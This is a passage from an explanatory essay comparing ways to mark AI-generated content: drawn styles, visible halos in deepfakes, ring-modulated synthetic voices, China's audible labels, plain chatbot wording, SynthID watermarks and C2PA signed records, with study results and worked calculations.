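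An output classifier is a second model that estimates how photographic each finished picture looks and rejects any above a threshold. It catches realistic pictures however the user asked for them, but a strict threshold will reject detailed paintings and a loose one will pass some convincing fakes. Users can also keep trying. If a classifier missed 1% of photorealistic pictures and each attempt were independent, someone who made 200 of them would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Daily caps on image generation, which Apple now has because its server models are expensive to run, would slow this down.

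Using the methods together helps, because a drawn-only model rarely produces a realistic image for the classifier to miss. None of these methods would have made a difference to "Any Style", however, because the company itself, not a user, added the way around the limit.

### Visible signs inside realistic footage

A drawn style changes the whole picture, so it doesn't work for someone who needs most of the picture to remain a recording. Documentary makers have this problem when a witness would be in danger if recognised. Coyle of the Associated Press describes the usual solutions as a shadowy figure with a distorted voice or a blur of pixels. Both hide the person's expression as well as their identity.

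*Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), David France's documentary about LGBTQ people escaping persecution in Chechnya, used AI to replace the faces of the people at risk. The team filmed volunteers in New York with nine cameras, matched them to the subjects by jawline and build, and used machine learning to lay the volunteers' faces over the subjects' while keeping the subjects' own expressions. France had promised the subjects a final say, and showed them the finished scenes so they could point out anything else that might identify them. The team had to change one person's jacket, for example, because it had been a gift.

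The filmmakers left a soft halo around each altered face, which they called "the tell", as Hogg reports in the trade magazine *VFX Voice*. They could have made the replacement undetectable but chose not to. In an interview quoted in ISPR's *New documentary highlights positive use of deepfake technology* (2020), effects supervisor Ryan Laney explained that the team made the halo stronger in the first 20 shots so that audiences would notice it. For Laney, the halo also showed at once who was in danger, since most of the Russian activists in the film appeared with their own faces. The film opens with a written notice, quoted by Screen Daily, that people fleeing for their lives "have been digitally disguised".

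France worried that the altered faces would unsettle viewers, and asked Thalia Wheatley, a Dartmouth professor, to help test several versions. The one they chose scored slightly higher for empathy than an uncovered face. France's own summary gives this result without numbers, so it suggests only that a visible sign of alteration need not put viewers off. The method also added nearly a year to post-production, according to MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Identity protection with deepfakes*. According to HPA's *Welcome to Chechnya*, Laney's team processed more than 400 shots, and Laney has since offered the method to other filmmakers.

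The halo shows viewers exactly which part of the footage is synthetic, which a drawn style or a label reading "AI-generated" can't do. But viewers have to learn what it means. Those who watch the film from the start read the notice and see the stronger effect, so they can then recognise the weaker one, but someone who sees only a ten-second clip from the middle might put the faint blur down to a poor camera.

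### Exaggerating the flaws

Other researchers have tried to make fake footage obvious by exaggerating its mistakes. Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Caricatures*, built a system that does this for deepfake videos of faces. They first asked people to paint over the areas that looked wrong in fake clips, collecting about 20,000 markings on 1,800 videos. They used these to train a model that produces a heat map of where a person would notice something odd. A second part decides whether the video is fake. If it is, a third part multiplies the change between one frame and the next by the heat map and a strength setting, then adds the result back in. This enlarges small unnatural movements, so the face ripples and warps.

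The researchers showed three groups of 30 people a mix of 50 real videos and 50 deepfakes chosen because people find them hard to recognise. Without help, participants recognised 53% of the fakes. A written warning on the fakes raised this to 78%, and the distortion raised it to 94%. In a further test, the distorted videos had an advantage of 14 percentage points after 0.3 seconds of viewing and 43 points after five seconds, but the participants who paid least attention did not benefit.

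Josephs, Fosco and Oliva's follow-up, *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tested conditions closer to ordinary browsing, with 180 people for each version of each condition.

| Viewing condition | Ordinary deepfakes recognised | Distorted deepfakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed, half of the videos fake | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| Only one video in five fake | 54.8% | 94.9% |
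| Two seconds of viewing | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67.4% | 92.6% |
| Blurred, compressed video | 65.5% | 93.2% |

The second row is the most relevant to social media, where fakes may be much rarer than one in five. When fakes are rare, people need stronger signs before calling something fake, and participants missed almost half of the ordinary deepfakes. The distorted fakes were obvious enough that their rarity hardly mattered.

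These numbers measure how well people recognize the distortion once software has put it on the right videos, since every fake in the distorted condition had been through the system. A separate comparison between distortion and a written prediction used the true answers in place of a real detector. Distortion worked better than text on medium and hard videos, because people changed their minds more often, but not on easy ones. A platform would have to rely on a detector that makes mistakes. A fake that it missed would play normally, and might look more trustworthy as a result. A real person whose video it wrongly flagged would appear with a rippling face, which is much harsher than a mistaken label. The test videos were also silent, closely cropped faces from a collection published in 2019, and the researchers left out any deepfake that looked identical to the real face.

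Newer fakes still have flaws to exaggerate, though perhaps fewer. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) catalogues the flaws that people can see in fake face images, and finds that faces from more recent and advanced models are not always harder to spot. People who learned the flaws of a particular model also did better than people who learned general ones. This suggests that a system for exaggerating flaws would need updates as new generators appear.

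A developer could avoid the detection problem by making its generator exaggerate its own flaws, because the developer already knows that all the output is synthetic. An art project, *Amplifying The Uncanny* (2020), did something like this with a model that made almost perfectly lifelike faces. Further training strengthened the traits that the system used to identify images as fake. The faces became stranger, with the worst distortions around the eyes, and then increasingly abstract. The artists stopped early to get the effect they wanted, and show a sample from after 500 rounds of training. A commercial developer could presumably stop even earlier, when the faces are plainly artificial but still pleasant enough to use, though customers might not accept them, given what happened to Apple's cartoons.

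### The drawn hospital after a screenshot

Suppose the picture of the flooded hospital had been an illustration from the 2024 version of Image Playground, and the same cropped screenshot had removed its caption. The screenshot would also have removed any label in the file name, but the picture would still look drawn. People who saw the repost wouldn't be able to tell whether a machine drew it, but a newspaper would be unlikely to print it as a photograph of the storm, the way the New Zealand Herald printed the realistic one.

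The two signs placed inside realistic footage would work less well in the same situation. A still from *Welcome to Chechnya* keeps the halo but loses the opening notice that explains it. A still from a distorted deepfake may show a warped face but not the rippling movement. The system also distorts only the copies it processes, so anyone with the original file can post an undistorted version.

Another tool can make the drawn hospital look real again. Many image generators can change a picture according to a written instruction, and PhoneArena (2026) reports that Apple's now lets users restyle images from their albums this way. Screenshots normally go into the album, so the same app that once would not make photographs could turn the illustrated hospital into one. Adobe's experimental camera app does the reverse. In *An AI playground for the Project Indigo camera app*, Levoy (2026) shows a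 photograph of a stone lantern becoming an ink drawing after a couple of taps.

Using a second generator to turn a drawing into a realistic picture gives a forger little that other generators don't already offer, a point Giannandrea made in 2024 about other tools in general. The drawing fixes the layout of the scene, and the second generator has to invent the brickwork, the water and the light. A forger could have typed "flooded hospital" into the second tool and got a realistic picture without the drawing. Conversion also requires a decision to deceive, or at least to make the scene look real. The person who cropped the caption may only have been careless, and cropping the caption from a drawn picture would not have produced a false photograph.

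## Voices and text designed to reveal a machine

Sound has no everyday equivalent of the drawn style, which tells people that no camera recorded a cartoon. A real actor usually voices the cartoon, so even a very silly voice doesn't suggest a machine. For decades nobody needed an equivalent. Listeners could often recognise early synthetic speech by its robotic tone, unnatural rhythm and poor joins between sounds, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). As with the AI look in pictures, nobody had designed these flaws as a sign of origin, and they faded as the systems improved.

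### How well people recognise synthetic voices

How well listeners can tell AI voices from real ones depends a great deal on the kind of AI voice. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared real recordings with two kinds of voice from the company ElevenLabs: generic voices, which belong to nobody in particular, and clones, which imitate a specific person (here from about four minutes of speech). One group of 50 listeners judged the generic voices to be human 41% of the time and the real ones 81%. A second group, which heard clones instead, judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, so they were in effect guessing.

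Both groups heard the same 40 real recordings, but the second group was much less willing to believe they were real, probably because the clones made everything sound suspect. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a similar change over time. In an online game, 1,768 people judged English clips, half of them real and half from 138 voice systems. Compared with a 2021 version of the game, accuracy on fakes barely changed (from 72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Some of that fall may come from a different choice of clips, but Lavan and colleagues used identical recordings for both groups, and their result makes it less likely that clip choice explains all of it.

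Clips from commercial services, the fakes people are most likely to meet, were the hardest to recognise. Players recognised 61.3% of them, compared with 75.4% of clips from an older type of system. Müller and Choong's detection software got 94.5% of all clips right, but such software often fails on voice systems that were not in its training data.

A voice clone can fool people by sounding like the right person, even if it wouldn't pass a careful test of whether it is human. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. A separate group, asked whether voices were real or AI-generated,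 recognised clones as AI 60.8% of the time.

Scam calls may be harder still. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had two people and two AI voices read the same scam scripts, and 22 listeners got only 37.5% of the clips right. Listeners treated pauses and "um" as signs of a person, but the scripts included these for both. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but the mistake is plausible because a synthetic voice can say "um" as easily as a person can.

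People may still hear a difference between real and synthetic speech without being able to use it to identify fakes. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of each clip that sounded artificial. On fully synthetic speech they did worse than chance, though the measure is harsh because marking only one second of a ten-second fake counts as missing the other nine. But the same listeners' ratings of how "mechanical" each voice sounded did differ between real and synthetic voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech without making them any better at identifying it. Müller and Choong's players did improve, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, though this may be because weaker players stopped sooner.

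### The ring modulator

In a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose putting synthetic speech through a ring modulator, a device or program that multiplies one sound by another. Listeners would notice the effect without training. They suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz (cycles per second) and a strength of at least 20%. The makers of *Doctor Who* used a ring modulator in the 1960s to turn an actor's voice into that of the Daleks, the programme's robotic villains.

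A simple way to write the effect is:

y(t) = (1 − d)·x(t) + d·x(t)·sin(2πft)

Here x(t) is the original sound at time t, y(t) is the result, f is the modulator's frequency and d is its strength, from 0 to 1. The first term is the original voice, slightly quieter. The second is the voice multiplied by a slow wave.

With f = 30 Hz and d = 0.25, the gentler of the two settings that Schneier and Raghavan demonstrate, the effect on a pure 200 Hz tone with a strength of 1 is simple to calculate. The first term reduces the tone's strength to 0.75. The second term multiplies two sine waves, which produces one wave at the difference of their frequencies and one at the sum, each with half the strength of the product. The output therefore gains tones at 170 Hz and 230 Hz, each with a strength of 0.125.

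A human voice contains many tones at once. Someone speaking at a pitch of 200 Hz also produces 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, and the modulator adds a pair of new tones around each. The added tones don't fit the evenly spaced series that vocal cords produce, which is largely why the result sounds unnatural.

The formula can also be read as a volume control that multiplies the voice by a number swinging between 0.5 and 1 thirty times a second. This explains the advantages that Schneier and Raghavan list. The effect is the same in any language because it changes the sound regardless of the words. Thirty swings a second make it audible even in a short clip. It runs in real time because a computer does only a little arithmetic on each sample of sound.

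The effect would also help listeners notice fake speech spliced into real recordings, an advantage the essay doesn't mention. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that accuracy in earlier studies was lowest, at 16%, for recordings that mix real and fake speech, while most studies of voice clones found between 60% and 80%. If every generator added the effect, a fake sentence in a real interview would be the only part that sounded rough.

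A program that knows the frequency can use the same arithmetic to remove the sign. At 25% strength the volume never falls below half, so the program can estimate the timing and strength of the swings and divide them out. A published standard frequency would make that easier. Dividing stops working only at a strength of 50% or more, where the volume reaches zero. Forging the sign is even easier. Schneier and Raghavan made their samples with a 50-line script, and anyone could run a genuine recording of a politician through a similar one and then claim it was AI-generated.

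### What it sounds like

Schneier and Raghavan write that the effect doesn't make speech harder to understand and is "universally 'robotic sounding'". They report no listening test for either claim. The closest thing to a test is the comment section, where readers had just heard an AI-made podcast about the essay with the effect at 25% and 40%.

At least four readers thought the samples sounded like a technical fault. One compared them to "a Teams call going bad", and others heard a bad connection or over-compressed audio. These are a few self-selected people, but they had just read that the voices were meant to sound robotic, and people without that hint would presumably be worse at recognizing the effect as deliberate. This matters most on the phone, where bad lines are common and a listener could mistake a machine for a person with poor reception, or the reverse. People could learn the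 convention, and a steady 30 Hz flutter is more regular than a failing connection, but they would have to be taught.

Some readers also found the samples unpleasant, and one who listened with headphones wrote that it "actually kind of hurts". Hearing research gives some support to these complaints. Sound whose volume rises and falls between 20 and 200 times a second has a quality called roughness. According to *Auditory roughness elicits defense reactions*, roughness is associated with unpleasantness and also occurs in screams and the cries of distressed babies. In *The rough sound of salience enhances aversion through neural synchronisation*, Arnal, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2019) played 16 people one-second trains of clicks at different rates and asked them to rate each from 1 (tolerable) to 5 (unbearable). Aversion peaked at 40 clicks a second and was high from 40 to 80, which is most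 of the band that Schneier and Raghavan suggest. Ratings from twelve more people followed much the same pattern at a lower volume.

Clicks are harsher than a voice whose volume dips by half, so the experiment doesn't show how unpleasant an hour of modulated speech would be. It does suggest choosing the bottom of the band. The review *Rough is salient* reports that people locate rough screams more quickly and accurately than smooth, neutral voices. Roughness is therefore both attention-getting and unpleasant, so a setting mild enough for an audiobook may be too mild to notice on a call.

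Effects other than a ring modulator might work better. The speech model in *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) mostly produced human voices, so the study added eight effects that users could turn up or down to make them robotic. These included a vocoder, four kinds of flanger (which mixes a sound with a slightly delayed copy of itself) and a setting that imitates the poor sound reconstruction of older speech software, but no ring modulator. The older software's sound seems promising to copy because many people have heard it from real machines, whereas the Daleks were fictional.

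Several of Schneier's readers proposed flat, inexpressive delivery instead. It would be more pleasant to listen to, but listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study tended to call monotone speech artificial whether the speaker was human or AI, and majorities mislabelled five of the eight human clips as AI. People who naturally speak in a flat voice would be the ones mistaken for machines.

### Who would pay for it, and who would ignore it

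The effect is a bigger problem for people with hearing loss. A reader who described their hearing as "just bad enough" found the 40% sample almost too garbled to follow, and another warned that a ring modulator makes speech nearly impossible to understand for some people with hearing problems. Blind people who use screen readers would have to put up with the effect for hours a day and learn nothing from it, because they already know the software is a machine.

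The hardest case is someone who speaks through a synthetic voice. Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, studied whether surgeons could have patients' voices cloned before removing much of the tongue, so that a device might later speak in the patient's own voice. Schneier and Raghavan want people to know whether they are talking to a person or a robot, but a rule that made these patients sound robotic would lead listeners to mistake a person for a robot. An exemption seems right, but providers would have to verify patients somehow, and a fraudster could try to pass as one.

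Fraudsters would also ignore the rule, though Schneier and Raghavan point out that this is true of every security standard. One well-known case partly supports their decision to aim at large companies. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call in which President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which sold instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. If ElevenLabs had put the effect on everything it produced, the recording would have sounded robotic, and the magician might not have looked for another tool for such a small job. Determined criminals would, and listeners might then take their clones for real voices because they lacked the effect.

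### China's audible label

China's mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), uses an audible label rather than a permanent change to the voice. It took effect on 1 September 2025 and allows two kinds of label. One is a spoken notice, at normal speed, that includes "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and says that the content is generated or synthesised. The other is a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". Either can go at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. For voice assistants, customer service and navigation, "start" and "end" refer to each turn in the conversation.

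The rhythm needs no translation, but few people know Morse, so most would have to learn it, as they would the modulator. Both forms leave the speech itself unaltered, which avoids nearly all the drawbacks described above. A spoken notice before every reply would get tiresome, but the accompanying rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also accept a prominent notice in the app's interface. An assistant on a phone screen can therefore show a line of text instead of mentioning AI aloud. When an app lets users download the audio, the file must carry the label.

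An audible label is easy to lose because it lasts only a few seconds. Cutting the first three seconds off a clip removes a notice at the start, and someone who forwards ten seconds from the middle of a speech may drop the label without meaning to. The rules forbid malicious removal but do not address careless removal. Users may also ask for audio without the label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves, and the provider must then keep records for at least six months.

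It is unclear whether listeners would heed a spoken warning. Erscoi and Kinnunen tested the opposite, a written label vouching that a clip came from a trusted source, and it had no overall effect on how accurately people found the synthetic parts. This is weak evidence about a spoken warning, which can't be overlooked in the same way.

### Plain wording in text

Text has no tone of voice to distort, so the closest equivalent is plain wording that makes no claims to a body, feelings or a life. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) collects examples from earlier research. Asked "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?", a chatbot can explain that language models have no physical form, or it can say that it can imagine how comforting that must be. In an extreme example, a chatbot answers a greeting by saying it is spending time with its four sisters.

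Cheng and colleagues built a score for how human a text sounds. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and have GPT-2, an older language model, estimate how probable each combination is. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability with "he" or "she" to the probability with "it". "Hello!" scores above zero because people usually say it, and computer code scores below zero. The scores broadly agreed with four annotators' judgements of which texts sounded human.

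They then scored more than 400,000 examples, including chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. The preferred answers were on average slightly less human-like. The gap was largest, at 4%, in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. For greetings, though, the preferred answers were about 3% more human-like, which makes sense, since few people want a mechanical reply to "Hi".

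I would not rely on the 4%. People choose between answers for many reasons, and in the sample pairs that Cheng and colleagues print, the plainer answer often comes from the stronger model, such as GPT-4 against the much weaker Falcon. Their second experiment is a better test. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one. Then they chose 500 prompts where the original and retrained models' answers differed clearly in tone, and showed people both answers.

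| Prompts from | Preferred the plainer model | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | 40% | 36% |
| PRISM | 44% | 35% |
| LMSys | 40% | 35% |
| UltraFeedback | 38% | 37% |

The overall difference is not statistically significant, so plainer wording did the model no measurable harm with these users. People who liked the plainer answers called them "less wordy", and one objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Others preferred the original because it was friendly and engaging. The data are all in English and the models are old. Cheng and colleagues also note that people prefer more empathetic language when they want emotional support, which is perhaps when a reminder that no person is there would matter most.

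An impersonal tone is still an easier change for a company to make than a visibly artificial picture, but it discloses much less. "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" is one of the examples of low human-like tone, yet it could appear in any encyclopedia. In Cheng and colleagues' large-scale scoring, chatbot answers scored lower than people's answers to the same prompts, but higher than ordinary web pages, most of which people wrote. A reader who took impersonal prose as a sign of a machine would therefore misidentify a great deal of human writing.

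An AI can identify itself by saying "I am an AI" or by refusing to pretend otherwise. One of Schneier's readers suggested making it a crime to deploy an AI that lies when someone asks whether it is one. That would cover phone calls as well as chats, and it wouldn't depend on listeners recognizing a synthetic voice. But it would only help people who are in the conversation and think to ask, not those who hear a recording or read a paragraph that a friend has pasted into an email.

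Pasted text also raises the problem of the patient with the cloned voice, on a much larger scale. A tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord wants the letter to say "I have lived here for eleven years and my children are cold". The sentence is true because it describes the tenant's own life. A chatbot that refused to write it would be useless for letters, but if the chatbot does write it, nothing in the wording shows the landlord that a machine was involved.

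## Invisible watermarks and signed file records

A machine-readable mark is meant to let software identify AI-generated content while leaving its look, sound or wording more or less unchanged. The landlord can't see that a chatbot drafted the tenant's letter, but software might be able to detect it. Such marks avoid most of the drawbacks of a cartoon style or a robotic voice. The furniture firm keeps its realistic sofa, and the patient who speaks through a cloned voice still sounds like a person. But nobody learns anything from the mark until someone runs the software.

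A watermark usually shows little more than that a certain kind of tool produced or edited the content. Provenance metadata can hold a detailed history of the content, but it is much easier to lose.

### How an image watermark works

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is a good example because its makers have described it in detail. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains the version for images, which adds the mark after the generator has made the image.

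The system consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a picture and returns a copy with tiny changes to its pixels. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which should be high only when those changes are present. The developers train the two together. In each round the encoder marks a picture, the training program alters the copy at random (by cropping, compressing or recolouring it, for example), and the decoder scores it along with unmarked pictures. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes. Written out, it looks for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise the average of

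ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random everyday change, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The last condition limits d, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, to a small amount ε.

Because the damage happens during training, the encoder learns to produce patterns that survive it. A larger ε would make the mark sturdier, but people might start to notice it. Packing a longer message into the mark has a similar drawback. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to other companies, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture, and Google can use such messages to tell its partners' pictures apart.

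To check that the mark was invisible, Gowal and colleagues compared original and marked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate within ten points of the 50% that guessing would give. Outside raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time, giving 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method. SynthID-O added fewer noticeable flaws than any of the seven rival methods.

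Some pictures are hard to watermark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues list flat logos, slow colour gradients, pixel art and sparse drawings, where the mark may be easier to see or destroy. They add that a developer can choose to leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked. This makes it hard to combine a simple drawn style with a hidden mark, because a simple cartoon has few places to hide one.

Other methods build the mark into the generation process, so the picture loses no quality. Google decided against this because each of these marks is tied to one generator, and a detector would have to cover every model and version. A mark added afterwards works with any generator, but anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can skip that step.

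### Where to set the threshold

The decoder's score has to become a yes or a no, and the developer must choose the score at which it does. A simplified detector shows what is at stake. Suppose it takes 100 readings from a picture and compares each with a secret pattern. An unmarked picture matches each reading with probability one half, like a coin toss, so it will usually match about 50. The chance that it matches 70 or more is

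P = [C(100,70) + C(100,71) + … + C(100,100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000039

where C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of 100. That is about 4 in 100,000, which sounds negligible. Over a billion unmarked images, though, it produces about 39,000 false flags.

A higher threshold results in fewer false flags but more missed marked pictures. The table assumes that cropping and compression have damaged a marked picture, leaving each reading right only 80% of the time.

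| Matches required | False flags per billion unmarked images | Damaged marked images found |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.8 million | over 99.9% |
| 70 | 39,000 | 99.4% |
| 75 | 280 | 91% |
| 80 | fewer than 1 | 56% |

The coin-toss assumption is too kind. Gowal and colleagues warn that the individual bits of real watermarks usually don't behave like fair coins. If readings tend to go wrong together, an unmarked picture will reach 70 matches more often than the formula predicts. They recommend measuring the rate directly. The developer runs the decoder on a large set of pictures known to be unmarked and compares each new picture with them:

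p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that scored at least as high) / (number of unmarked pictures + 1)

If a new picture is compared with 9,999 unmarked ones and scores higher than all of them, it gets p = 1/10,000, the lowest possible value. Showing that a threshold causes only one false flag per billion images would therefore take about a billion unmarked test pictures. The developer can also run the same test against marked pictures and have the detector give no verdict when the two results don't show whether the new picture is marked.

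Gowal and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 0.1% in their published tests. That rate is acceptable for a person checking a single suspicious picture, but not for a platform that checks everything. If a platform checked a million pictures and 1,000 carried the mark, it would find nearly all of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about 999 others, so about half its flags would be mistakes. Google's public detector may use a stricter threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy rates in the accompanying documents, only an acknowledgment that the detector can, in very rare cases, flag content that never had a watermark.

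### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving each candidate a probability and then picking one at random. OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several altered sets of these probabilities, and a secret key determines which set the model uses at each step. Suppose "cold" and "chilly" each have a 50% chance of coming next. One set might raise "cold" to 70% and another lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. One word is not enough to detect the watermark, but a detector with the key can check whether the words in a long passage follow the pattern more often than chance would explain.

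The method only works where the model has a choice of words. Code, the answer to a sum or a passage the user asked the model to repeat leaves little room for a pattern. The EU's code of practice doesn't require a watermark in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Copying and pasting preserves the mark, but translation or heavy rewriting can remove it.

Even when nobody has rewritten the text, text watermarks are much harder to detect than image watermarks. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts, translated them into all 24 official EU languages and set the detector's false alarm rate at 1%, ten times the rate in Google's image tests. Detection rates ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. OpenAI could improve detection in the weaker languages by strengthening the watermark. At a 1% false alarm rate, a school that checked 1,000 essays its pupils had written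 themselves would wrongly flag about ten.

### What a signed record contains

C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. According to its explainer, a camera, editing program or generator that supports the standard writes a set of statements, called assertions, when it saves a file. These can cover when and where the content originated, which tools changed it, and whether an AI system made any of the changes. The record also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the content, so changing a single pixel produces a different hash.

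The software then signs the record with a private key, which only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't produce new signatures. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a "manifest" is a single unit containing the assertions, the claim that ties them together and the signature.

A viewer's app recalculates the hash to see whether the content has changed since signing. It also checks the signature and looks up the signer on a trust list of approved companies. C2PA (2025) keeps a separate list of services that certify the time of signing, so a record can remain valid after the signer's certificate expires. Google says its Pixel 10 phones can create these time-stamps offline.

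A valid record shows that nobody has altered the record or the content since signing and that the signer was on the list, but not that the assertions are true or that the scene is real. A photograph of a staged flood can have a valid record. C2PA is clear about this, but its explainer also describes the badge shown to viewers as a signal that the content is "authentic and intact". Many people will probably read "authentic" as "real".

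The history can also have gaps. If a photographer crops a signed photo in an old program that ignores the record, then opens it in a newer one that signs it again, the new record may not show the crop, even though the new signer implicitly vouches for that edit. A program that makes a collage can check each source picture's record when the user adds it, but later viewers don't have the source pictures and must rely on that check.

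Records can also reveal too much. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed the software. Later she films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. The file may identify her, even though she hasn't used AI. The core C2PA standard leaves out people's identities, but extensions can add them. OpenAI keeps details of the user and the prompt out of its own marks. The risk therefore depends on each company's design, and a filmmaker in a hurry is unlikely to know what her software writes into the file.

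### Damage, removal and forgery

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and its rivals on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 common changes, chosen because phones and social media apps make them easy. The table gives the share of marked photographs that detectors still recognised when each change was at its most severe, with false alarms at 0.1%. The right-hand column gives the best rival, which varies by row.

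| Change | SynthID-O | Best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% |
| Text or logos on top | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 100% |
| Changes of shape, such as rotation | 99.97% | 76.0% |
| Several changes at once | 98.1% | 56.0% |
| All of the above | 99.7% | 83.4% |

The second-to-last row is probably the closest to a picture that someone has screenshotted, cropped and reposted. In that row, SynthID-O missed about one photograph in fifty, while the best rival missed more than two in five. One rival, StegaStamp, did very well against noise and compression, but raters noticed more flaws in its pictures than in any other method's, another example of the trade-off between sturdiness and invisibility.

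Google ran these tests itself on the version it licenses to partners, and they cover only photographs. That is sensible, because a convincing fake photograph is more likely to mislead people than a sketch, but the figures shouldn't be applied to cartoons, which are harder to mark.

Signed records are much less durable. According to OpenAI, even resizing or converting a file can break them. C2PA's explainer acknowledges that people can remove them and describes a partial remedy, in which the company that made the picture stores a copy of the record online and uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the image to find it. This only helps if the company keeps those copies and the viewer's app checks for them.

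A checker can also find one mark in a file but not the other. In the sample response in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the checker finds a trusted record that names OpenAI as the issuer, but no SynthID mark. One missing mark is therefore weak evidence that the file lacks the other.

The damage discussed so far is accidental, and Google's main results don't measure deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible. They aim to make removal slow and expensive for someone without access to the inside of the system, and they report that SynthID withstands weak off-the-shelf removal tools. A determined person with time and skill would probably succeed. Google can update its detector to meet a new attack, but it can't change the mark in pictures that people have already posted, so a weakness in an old encoder remains in every picture it marked.

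Watermarks can also be forged. A fake one could discredit a real photograph of a politician, much as a ring modulator could discredit a real recording. SynthID ties each pattern to the picture it marks, which should make the mark hard to copy onto another picture. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company could also keep a fingerprint of everything its generators make and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But the fingerprints cost money to store, and accidental matches become more common as the collection grows.

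A forged record does the opposite harm. It can make a fake seem authentic, which leaves someone who trusts the record worse off than someone who never checked. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image with a valid record that identifies it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app has C2PA's highest current security rating, so the forgery can't be blamed on one company's carelessness.

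### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people will benefit from these marks only if a platform reads them and adds a label. Gowal and colleagues, who designed SynthID, expect software to check most of what people share on the web. They worked hard to make the decoder fast because it would then run far more often than the encoder.

Platforms are some way from that. In the test cited earlier, they left many marked uploads unlabelled and often stripped the marks. The stripping matters as much as the missing labels, because a careful user who downloads the picture to check it will find no record, even if the platform had read it a moment earlier. One test can't show how every platform behaves, and people may not notice a label when there is one.

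Platforms that do read the records can also mislead people. Instagram checks for C2PA data, and according to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, it put AI labels on pictures that photographers insisted they had taken themselves. YouTube's information box described one of Buchanan's forged videos as captured with a camera. In both cases the platform turned a technical record into a short public statement that was wrong or at least disputed.

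Some apps now let users see a file's record. *Google Messages adds AI-detection to every chat photo* (The News International, September 2026) describes a feature that shows the editing history of photos, videos and audio in conversations, including any use of AI. This is useful in private chats because people often forward pictures there without the original caption, but it works only if the record is still attached when the file reaches the chat.

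### Who uses the marks and who can check them

Google's total of marked images and videos was more than 100 billion in May 2026. By October it had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google puts the number of checks at 1 million a day. If both totals are roughly right and count the same things, about 570 million new marked items appeared each day between the two dates, or several hundred for every check. Not every picture needs checking, but the comparison suggests that the marks will do little for the public unless platforms read them automatically.

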